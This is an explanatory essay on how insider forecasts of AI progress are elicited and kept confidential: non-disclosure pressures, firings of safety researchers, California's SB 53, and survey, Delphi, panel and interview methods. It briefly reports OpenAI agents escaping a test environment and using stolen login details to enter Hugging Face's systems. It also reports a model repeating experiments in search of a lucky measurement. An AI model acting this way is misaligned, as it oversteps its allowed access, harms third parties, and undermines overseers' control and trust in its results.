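# Confidential Forecasts of AI Progress from Industry Insiders

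## What AI insiders know, why they stay silent, and what confidentiality can hide

A confidential forecast of AI progress is a prediction, usually a probability or a date, that an insider gives on condition that some part of it is not made public. Insiders work at an AI company or have privileged access to one, so they know things about its models that the public does not. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves collect these forecasts by elicitation, which means any structured way of getting people to state their judgement. They run anonymous surveys, poll staff, take private briefings, and set up employee-only prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability. These methods differ widely in what they hide and from whom.

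The effort makes sense only if insiders know something worth asking about. On the evidence of 2026, they do.

### What insiders see first

Staff at the AI company Anthropic began using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported test results and risk judgements for the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. By late June, four months after staff first used Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) had introduced a successor for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology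 and cybersecurity.

The head start matters most to a forecaster when it concerns the trend. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were above the previous trend. It measured this with a capability index that combines scores from about 300 models on hundreds of tests. Anyone can compute a version of the index from public scores, but most of the tests in Anthropic's version are internal, and the two versions give different numbers. An outsider estimating the trend in March 2026 would have lacked Mythos Preview's score and much of the data behind the earlier models' scores.

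Some of what insiders know is never expressed as a number. Anthropic's risk policy sets a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses, roughly, if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company once used a set of automated research tasks to rule this out, since a model that failed them was not close to the threshold. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of them, so the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the line, based mainly on daily use, as weighed by the officer who oversees the risk policy. The company conceded that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

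To illustrate that judgement, Anthropic published a few of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation task, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. In another, a user asked the model twice to fact-check a tutorial and still found errors afterwards. Engineers who had spent weeks with the model had seen hundreds of its successes and failures, so they could judge how far it was from replacing a colleague. Nobody outside the company could judge this, even with the three published excerpts.

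Anthropic had also reported, from a survey of its staff, a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that a literal fourfold speed-up of everything employees do would cut the median estimate for automating an AI company's coding from four years to about 1.3. Redwood Research did not believe the literal reading. It guessed that the speed-up was about 1.55, and suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. The public had almost no other direct evidence and no way to check. Asking twenty well-placed employees a precise question might have moved an outside forecast by years, in either direction.

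This advantage has limits. An engineer at one company knows little about its rivals, may know little about other teams' work, and sees the coming months far better than the coming decade. But the coming months are also where outsiders most lack information.

### What keeps insiders quiet

The most obvious obstacle is that AI companies' contracts require staff to keep unreleased models, training methods and results secret. Few contracts forbid opinions such as forecasts, but a good forecast is hard to separate from the facts behind it. Suppose an engineer has said for years that AI will automate most AI research by 2031, then changes the date to 2028 in the month a large training run ends. Rivals have learned something about the run. An engineer who wants to avoid trouble will find it simpler to say nothing than to work out which statements would breach the contract.

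Financial interests also discourage insiders from speaking publicly, though less evenly. Many employees hold shares or options, so what they say in public can change their own wealth and their colleagues'. In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" to AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). If a chief executive is criticized for talking about danger before a listing, a junior researcher has good reason to avoid the subject. Talk of fast progress and large markets carries less risk, and may even raise the share price. So share ownership probably reduces the number of public forecasts and also skews the remaining ones toward fast progress and large markets, and away from danger.

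In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance there, refused, expecting to give up most of his family's net worth. After the report, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company then released former staff from most of these terms. The agreements show how easily a company can silence people whose savings are in its shares, and they applied to former employees, who are otherwise the insiders freest to talk.

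Loyalty is harder to document, but it may keep more people quiet than contracts do. Many people who work on AI safety joined these companies because they thought they could do more good inside than out, and a public warning puts both their position and their friendships at risk. Getting a warning out through official channels can also be hard. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published.

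Insiders who want to speak publicly usually resign first. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and then warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that one House Democrat called for action "with urgency" after that week's warnings from Anthropic insiders. The Speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing the next month, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such warnings clearly carry weight, but they are a poor sample of what insiders think, because people who resign in order to speak are likely to be more alarmed than those who stay, and their knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

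Employees who stay still fear being fired. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They could not establish what the two, who had both worked on safety, had allegedly leaked. The Decoder, drawing on Vox, counted at least seven departures from OpenAI's long-term safety work in the months after November 2023, including these two. Elsewhere, staff have lost their jobs or faced charges over bets they allegedly placed with inside knowledge.

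Insiders now have in mind the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped the closed environment where it was testing them and used stolen login details to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

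OpenAI's account differs sharply from that of the three researchers it fired. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

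The researchers answered with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had granted that access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

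No outside body has tested either account, and OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled. It may have good grounds that it cannot disclose. Even so, when a company fires people for breaking a rule and does not say what they did, their colleagues have to guess what the rule covers. Cautious ones are likely to interpret it broadly, and may decide not to answer a stranger's questionnaire about AI timelines.

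### What whistleblower law protects

California passed the best-known law on the subject, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer of frontier AI models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting certain dangers, and may not retaliate when they do. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with their directors each quarter.

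All of this depends on narrow definitions. A "covered employee", in FindLaw's text of the law, is someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The report must concern a breach of the law's own transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

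Suppose an employee thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do all of the company's research by 2028. The law almost certainly does not protect someone who reports that opinion, because the opinion does not concern a danger to the public, let alone one of the three kinds on the list. But a safety researcher with good reason to think that the next model will evade its developer's control and cause many deaths could probably report that and claim protection. Forecasts can also be evidence that a company has broken the law. SB 53 forbids the largest developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee may report a breach to the authorities. If a company publicly described a risk as remote while its staff privately rated it likely, the staff forecasts would help to show the breach.

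Legal protection depends as much on who receives a disclosure as on what it contains. Tech Policy Press, which finds the law's definition of a covered employee too narrow, describes the protections as being for staff who warn the public. But the statute lists only the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate as recipients, which leaves out journalists and survey organisers. METR is a private nonprofit, so Korbak's conversations with it would not obviously have qualified either.

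*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by LawAI, identifies further gaps in the law. It doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could cost it more. People who report to the Attorney General have no guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality. Companies' internal channels are supposed to be anonymous, but LawAI expects that companies could often work out who wrote a report, especially if only a few people may use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

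### What confidentiality can hide

That last point depends on the difference between "anonymous" and "confidential", terms that survey organisers use loosely. An answer is anonymous if the people collecting it cannot link it to a name. It is confidential if they know who gave it and promise not to tell. Confidentiality therefore relies on the collector's choice to keep the name secret, and a court order, a hacker or a new director could still expose it.

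Anonymity can also fail without anyone breaking a promise. If a questionnaire sent to 200 employees omits names but includes questions about team, seniority and years at the company, the three answers together may fit only one person. A distinctive phrase in a written comment can also identify its author.

An aggregate combines several people's forecasts into one figure, such as a mean or a median. It usually hides individual answers well, but it can reveal them when the group is small. Suppose three colleagues put the chance of an event at 90%, 60% and 30%, and the organiser publishes only the mean, 60%. If the first and third share their forecasts with each other, they can multiply the mean by three and subtract their own two figures to get the second colleague's exact forecast.

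A promise of confidentiality can apply to an insider's name, their individual answer or the combined result, and each can be kept from some parties but not others. The table shows what hiding each one achieves.

| Hidden from | The name | The single answer | The combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Guards against dismissal or a stalled career | Stops managers from guessing the author by the detail | Denies managers the chance to suppress it |
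| Organiser | Guards against leaks, court orders and broken promises | Needs added noise or cryptography | Rare, since the organiser usually computes it |
| Rival companies | Makes the author harder to target or poach | Conceals a research direction | Conceals how far ahead the company thinks it is |
| Government | Spares the author a summons | Conceals trade secrets from regulators | Conceals a possible reason to regulate |
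| Public | Spares the author press attention | Prevents quotation out of context | Prevents hype, panic and jumps in share prices |

"Confidential" can mean that the forecaster is anonymous or that the forecast is kept from the public. If a survey collects no names and publishes its median, even the organizers don't know who gave which forecast, but anyone can see the result. In a closed briefing to a ministry, officials may know exactly who said what, while the public never learns that the meeting took place.

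An employee mostly cares about the first column. The company wants to protect its research, so it cares more about the other two, and it can object to a leaked result without knowing who supplied it. Someone who gives secret facts to an anonymous survey has therefore still broken their confidentiality agreement, though anonymity makes them harder to catch.

### Scoring a forecast

Secrecy has a downside, because forecasts are most useful when someone can check them later. The standard tool for checking them is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

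Suppose the event the three colleagues forecast happens. The one who said 90% missed by 0.1 and scores 0.01, the one who said 60% scores 0.16, and the one who said 30% scores 0.49. Their scores average 0.22, and their pooled forecast of 60% does better, at 0.16. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of the three forecasts. It would be the same if the event had not happened, because the average would then be 0.42 and the pool would score 0.36. A simple mean of forecasts can never score worse than its members do on average, which is a good argument for collecting many opinions. It can score worse than its best member, though, as it did here. If the survey was anonymous, nobody can identify that person and give them more weight next time.

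Forecasters also score better on average when they report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 60% and says so can expect a score of 0.24. If the same person says 90%, to please an employer or to make a headline, the expected score worsens to 0.33. This penalty discourages exaggeration only if somebody keeps the record and the forecaster cares about it. When opinions aren't scored, the penalty can't counter the pressures of money and loyalty.

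Calibration, a related but separate test, measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster rates at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose that ten out of twenty events happen. A forecaster who said 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster gave 90% to ten of the events, nine of which happened, and 10% to the other ten, one of which happened. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because those forecasts separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

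Both measures need many questions with known answers, which are hard to get in AI forecasting. A prediction about 2035 yields only one result, and not until 2035. Short-range questions can be scored sooner, but the answers to some of the most important ones are also secret. Anthropic currently decides, partly on an officer's judgement, whether one of its own models has compressed two years of AI progress into one, so an outsider scoring a forecast on that question would have to take the company's word for the outcome.

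## Anonymous surveys, interviews and expert panels

Hiding forecasters' names makes it harder to score them, so it is worth doing only if it changes what they say. The best evidence on whether it does comes from economics, where some surveys name the person behind each forecast and others don't, and outcomes are known every few months.

### How economists forecast under their own names

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked why forecasters with similar data publish such different forecasts. They used twenty years of growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a US newsletter that prints forecasts with the names of the firms behind them. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual one, yet many forecasters strayed far from it year after year. They argued that an employer gains much more from the publicity when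 newspapers call its economist the best of the year than from having an economist who is always roughly right.

Suppose forty forecasters all know that growth next year will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and that those who name the right figure will share the press attention equally. If all forty say 2%, each can expect one eightieth of the attention. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it, which is twenty times better. Forecasters keep switching until ten say 1%, twenty say 2% and ten say 3%, when nobody gains by moving. They then appear to disagree widely, although all forty believe the same thing. The model implies that the firms with most to gain from publicity will stray furthest from the average, and the differences between industries in the Blue Chip data were consistent with that.

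Publishing under their own names can also lead forecasters to move their forecasts toward the consensus. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and a forecaster's private research points to 4%. If the forecaster gives the two equal weight, their honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume honesty will infer from a 3% forecast that the research pointed to 4%, and the research will look poor if growth comes in at 3%. So the forecaster publishes 2.5%, which suggests research that pointed to 3%. Clients eventually learn to allow for this. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the shading then stops working, but forecasts become vaguer because clients can believe only a rough indication of what the forecaster knows.

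In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) tested whether withholding forecasters' names makes a difference. The economist Owen Lamont had found that forecasters in Business Week's annual survey, which prints their names, made more extreme predictions as they gained experience. Stark ran the same test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia does not reveal who made which forecast, and did not find the pattern. Anonymity is a plausible but unproven explanation, since the two surveys also differ in their panels and timing.

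Named AI forecasters face pressure both to stand out and to conform. A founder competing for investors and media attention gains from predicting a striking date, while an engineer whose manager will read the forecast is safer staying close to the company's position. Public AI timelines could therefore vary more or less than the forecasters' real beliefs, and nobody can tell which from the timelines alone.

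### What the Federal Reserve's transcripts revealed

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, came closer to a real experiment. It used to tape its meetings so that staff could write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993, during a dispute with Congress, it emerged that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish these and later transcripts after a five-year delay.

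Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the 149 meetings that Alan Greenspan chaired. They used software that sorts text into 40 topics to measure what each member talked about before and after the 1993 decision to publish transcripts. Other things also changed around 1993, so they compared newer members with long-serving ones. Publicity should affect newer members more because they still have a reputation to make.

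It led newer members to prepare better for the committee's discussions of the economy, where they covered more topics and cited more figures. In discussions of interest rates, they took less part in the debate and stayed closer to mainstream views. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised came up later in colleagues' remarks. By that measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of frankness.

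This suggests that anonymity can also make answers worse. People who know that nobody will trace a forecast to them have less reason to soften it, but also less reason to think about it. A busy engineer can type 50% into every box of an anonymous form in half a minute. The interest-rate setters, however, were discussing their own decisions, with hours to prepare and staff to help, so they may have felt more discipline than any questionnaire could produce.

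The Philadelphia Fed gives each forecaster in its survey a permanent identification number and publishes individual forecasts under those numbers, so anyone can score a forecaster over many years without knowing their name. Although people call the survey anonymous, it is, strictly speaking, confidential, because the bank can match numbers to names.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts see each other's arguments without knowing who made them, by replacing a meeting with a series of questionnaires. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the early 1950s for the US Air Force.

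Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the first trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, more than a decade after they ran it, because the study had been secret. They recruited seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Each had to think like a Soviet planner, choose targets in American industry, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a set amount.

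The procedure has changed little since:

1. The organiser picks the experts, keeps them apart and sends each the same questions. They give an estimate, their reasons, and any facts they would need to do better.
2. The organiser removes the names and compiles the spread of estimates, the reasons and the requested facts.
3. Everyone receives this summary and may revise. Organisers often ask those far from the middle to explain themselves.
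4. The cycle repeats until the answers stop moving much.

Dalkey and Helmer used five questionnaires and some interviews. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the end, the highest estimate was only about twice the lowest.

The organiser of a Delphi panel usually never reveals who took part, even after the final report. According to *Delphi method*, an unsigned encyclopedia article, this is meant to stop any participant's authority, personality or reputation from dominating the others. A junior researcher who has spent the week testing the newest model may well say nothing in a room with a famous laboratory head, but a Delphi form presents both of their estimates without names.

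A narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. Some experts will move toward the median without being persuaded, because that is less work than defending an outlying number. The organiser also has a lot of power, since participants learn about each other's views only through the organiser's summary. Dalkey and Helmer conceded that they had led the experts to some extent by choosing which information to pass on.

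The method depends on panelists sharing their reasons, which is a particular problem for AI insiders because their best reason may be a test result that their employer forbids them to mention. An insider who has seen such a result can give a high number but has to leave the explanation blank or vague. The other panelists ignore the unexplained outlier, and the summary then encourages the best-informed panelist to move toward everyone else's estimates.

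### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Most surveys of AI researchers ask once, with no feedback between participants, and collect numerical estimates. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest in October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that this raised the response rate substantially.

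Each invitation carried a private link, and recipients learned that the results would be anonymised. By the strict definition this was a promise of confidentiality, since both the link and the payment could be traced to a named person. Researchers may want to keep that connection so they can see how individuals change their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey, from 2019, whose organisers did this by going back to people who had answered an AI Impacts questionnaire in 2016. They could do so only because somebody had kept a record of the respondents' identities.

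Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

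Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by one date and 50% by a later one. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The resulting dates are often called medians, but 2047 is the year by which the respondents' probabilities average 50%, with some people close to certain and others close to zero.

The forecasts for tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the question on all occupations, respondents considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation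 seem further off. Respondents were also told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, but only in the task question. Grace and colleagues did not know which explanation was right.

A second experiment in the survey changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group forecast a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks within 17 years, and the second within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally because they had no evidence that either was more accurate.

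Most people took from the survey that the forecast date for tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. That shift is real in the sense that the organisers asked the same question in the same two forms both times, but it is about a fifth of the 69-year gap between the two wordings. Trends in the answers to one question are therefore more informative than any single date.

Wording had odder effects on the answers about danger. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen *because humans could not control the AI*, though the probability should be no higher, since that is only one way it could happen. In a separate study of college graduates, Karger and colleagues (2023) got an extinction risk estimate of 5% when they asked for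 a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

Respondents' answers depended on the form of the question even when they had nothing to fear, so the problem has little to do with candour. The promise of anonymity made it harder to fix, because nobody could publicly ask respondents to explain puzzling answers.

The survey is also getting old. It predates most of the progress that insiders now talk about, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report from early 2026 by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, still treated it as the most recent large survey of experts.

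### A panel that keeps coming back

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow people's views over time and score their forecasts, which a one-off survey can't do. LEAP sends the same people five or six questions roughly every month and plans to continue for at least three years.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute also ties pay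 to accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known soon enough, which gives people a reason to answer carefully that a fully anonymous survey does not.

The industry group is less useful than it looks as a guide to what insiders think. Only 20 of its 76 members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute invited and only 8% of those who answered, so they were about two-fifths as likely to respond as everyone else. The institute corrects for this by giving each lab employee's answer about twice the normal weight, but that can't supply the views of those who didn't respond. If the people with the most sensitive knowledge are also the most cautious about questionnaires, giving their colleagues' answers more weight won't make up for their absence.

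LEAP is confidential but not anonymous, because the institute has to pay its experts, check their employers, score their forecasts and compare their answers from year to year. It protects experts' identities from outsiders mainly by publishing medians and spreads for whole groups. The written explanations are more sensitive because, unlike a number, an explanation can identify its author. The experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words of them in the first three surveys.

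Experts' answers to one question went wrong for a reason unrelated to secrecy. The institute had written three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The paper reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

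But four days after the paper came out, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quoted the question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would in 2030 choose each scenario as the best match. The answers therefore forecast vote shares rather than probabilities. The two can differ greatly, since a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote has a close to 100% chance of winning.

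Two experts can give the same forecast of a panel's vote while holding different beliefs about AI progress, so nobody can recover their beliefs from the forecast. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 10% to call it rapid if it isn't. That expert's best single guess at the share voting "rapid" is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. A second expert is sure that progress will be moderate but also answers 25%, because they think a quarter of the panel are enthusiasts who will call any progress rapid.

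The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 will disagree about whether progress was "rapid", and no fact will settle the question, so the institute will use the panel's own vote to score and reward the forecasts. Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, defended presenting the answers as probabilities when Bouchard first objected. After further argument, the institute changed its text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

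That correction fixed the report, but the data were still flawed. The scenarios ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to having read the question as asking for an ordinary probability. Others probably did too, so the 23% mixes answers to two different questions. It would have been safer to ask each expert first for their own probability, without scoring it, and then for their vote.

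Bouchard also objected that the slowest scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and the choices may have nudged them toward thinking that such progress was the minimum. Murphy replied that "best matching" covered slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Their disagreement was partly about how good AI was in 2025, and the question couldn't separate that from how fast AI would improve.

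In the panel's eighth round, the institute repeated for the first time a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040, and asked for dates for artificial general intelligence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Asking the same people the same question removes the effect of wording from comparisons over time, provided they don't drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell 23% between the first and second rounds and 4% between the second and third.

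### Twenty-five conversations

Interviews reveal more than questionnaires do about why people believe what they do, and they let the researcher correct misunderstandings on the spot. In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers about the possibility that AI will automate AI research (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

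Of the 182 people invited to be interviewed, 25 agreed (about 14%). Seven were found by searching for people who had written relevant papers, eight through workshops at two large AI conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations by earlier interviewees. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

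Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with a consent script. Participants could skip questions, and could withdraw or change their answers for 48 hours, until the researchers had removed names from the transcript. In the script, the researchers promised to delete recordings, generalise details that might identify someone indirectly, and delete even the anonymised transcripts when the research ended. Participants could also review their quotes before publication, which is valuable because an insider is the best judge of which phrases a manager would recognise. The review also lets participants tone down frank remarks.

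Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path in which models become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, then run whole research projects with little human help. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could keep improving themselves.

The researchers' views on how smooth the path would be varied with their employer. Most of those at frontier companies thought steady improvement of current methods would be enough. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting a model to recognise an original idea. All the researchers at frontier companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One academic doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the question.

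The interviews support at least three explanations for the split. First, company researchers have seen more. One described watching, from inside, a series of confident arguments about what AI could not do turn out to be wrong. Second, companies attract believers and have investors to impress, as several sceptics pointed out. Third, academics have reasons to be careful. One participant said that people who raise the idea in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another said that academics worried about losing funding.

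Academics as well as company employees may need anonymity in surveys. Employees have contracts and shares to worry about, but a professor who privately expects explosive progress may also need protection from the judgment of colleagues and grant committees. If so, a survey that protects only employees will make the gap between the two groups' forecasts look wider than it is.

Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, report that the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. The two findings may not conflict, because LEAP's industry group consists mostly of people outside the five leading companies, and LEAP asked mainly about measurable outcomes such as electricity use and working hours. Field and colleagues asked about self-improvement, the subject on which inside experience should count most.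 They also recruited partly by asking participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, so their sample may contain more disagreement than the field does.

The study also shows how confidentiality makes results harder to check. Its summary says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use. The results section says that 20 participants addressed the question clearly. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The two counts may rest on different definitions. Field did the main coding alone and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the transcripts into categories for the charts, so there is no second person's coding to compare with Field's. Once the team deletes the transcripts, as it promised to, outsiders will be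 unable to determine why the counts differ.

The team recorded the calls on Google Meet and gave the anonymised transcripts to Anthropic's Claude. Participants included staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either company looked at the material, and their terms of service may well forbid it. Still, employees who agree to speak in confidence about their employer would probably like to know in advance that the conversation will pass through its computers.

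### How a small sample gives people away

The study's table of participants gives each person a number, a type of employer and a role. Twenty of the 25 participants share a category with at least one other person: seven research scientists at frontier companies, four former ones, three professors, four PhD students and two scientists at large technology firms. The other five are each alone in their category: a postdoctoral fellow, a PhD student from a neighbouring field, a startup founder, a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit and a research scientist at a nonprofit.

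There are many startup founders, so that description alone does not identify the only one among the 25 participants. But the paper also explains how the team recruited, and much of that process used public lists of authors. Someone could search the papers accepted at the workshops the study names for authors who had started a company, and perhaps five would fit. Colleagues could identify the founder more easily because they may remember who was asked to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal networks in which people recommended one another.

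The quotes further narrow down who the participants could be, though each detail is harmless alone. The table lists several PhD students without telling them apart, but an appendix names the university of one of them. It also gives the country where one professor works. The consent script had told participants that quotes would be labelled with a number and an occupational group, and its example named a type of institution and a country, so some of them had agreed to roughly this. But people can easily agree to such a rule before they know how few others will share their description.

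The participant numbers add to the risk because they link everything one person says. A reader who recognises participant 9 from a single turn of phrase can attribute every other remark by participant 9, including any criticism of an employer. The permanent numbers in the Philadelphia Fed's survey have the same drawback. They let researchers score a forecaster over decades, but identifying the forecaster once would expose all of those forecasts.

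One remedy is to merge categories until everyone shares a description with several others. Computer scientists call a table *k*-anonymous if every combination of published details fits at least *k* people in it. The table of 25 has a *k* of one. Merging it into three groups, current and former frontier staff (11), academics (9) and everyone else (5), would raise *k* to five. But readers could then no longer tell whether former staff spoke differently from current staff, which is one of the more interesting things to know.

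Merging also fails to hide who said what when everyone in a group gives the same answer. The study reports that all the participants from frontier companies regularly discussed self-improving AI at work. Anyone who knows that a certain employee was interviewed therefore knows that this employee said so, even without a participant number. This fact would not embarrass anyone, but if the seven had agreed that their employers' safety tests were inadequate, reporting that in the same way would have exposed all of them.

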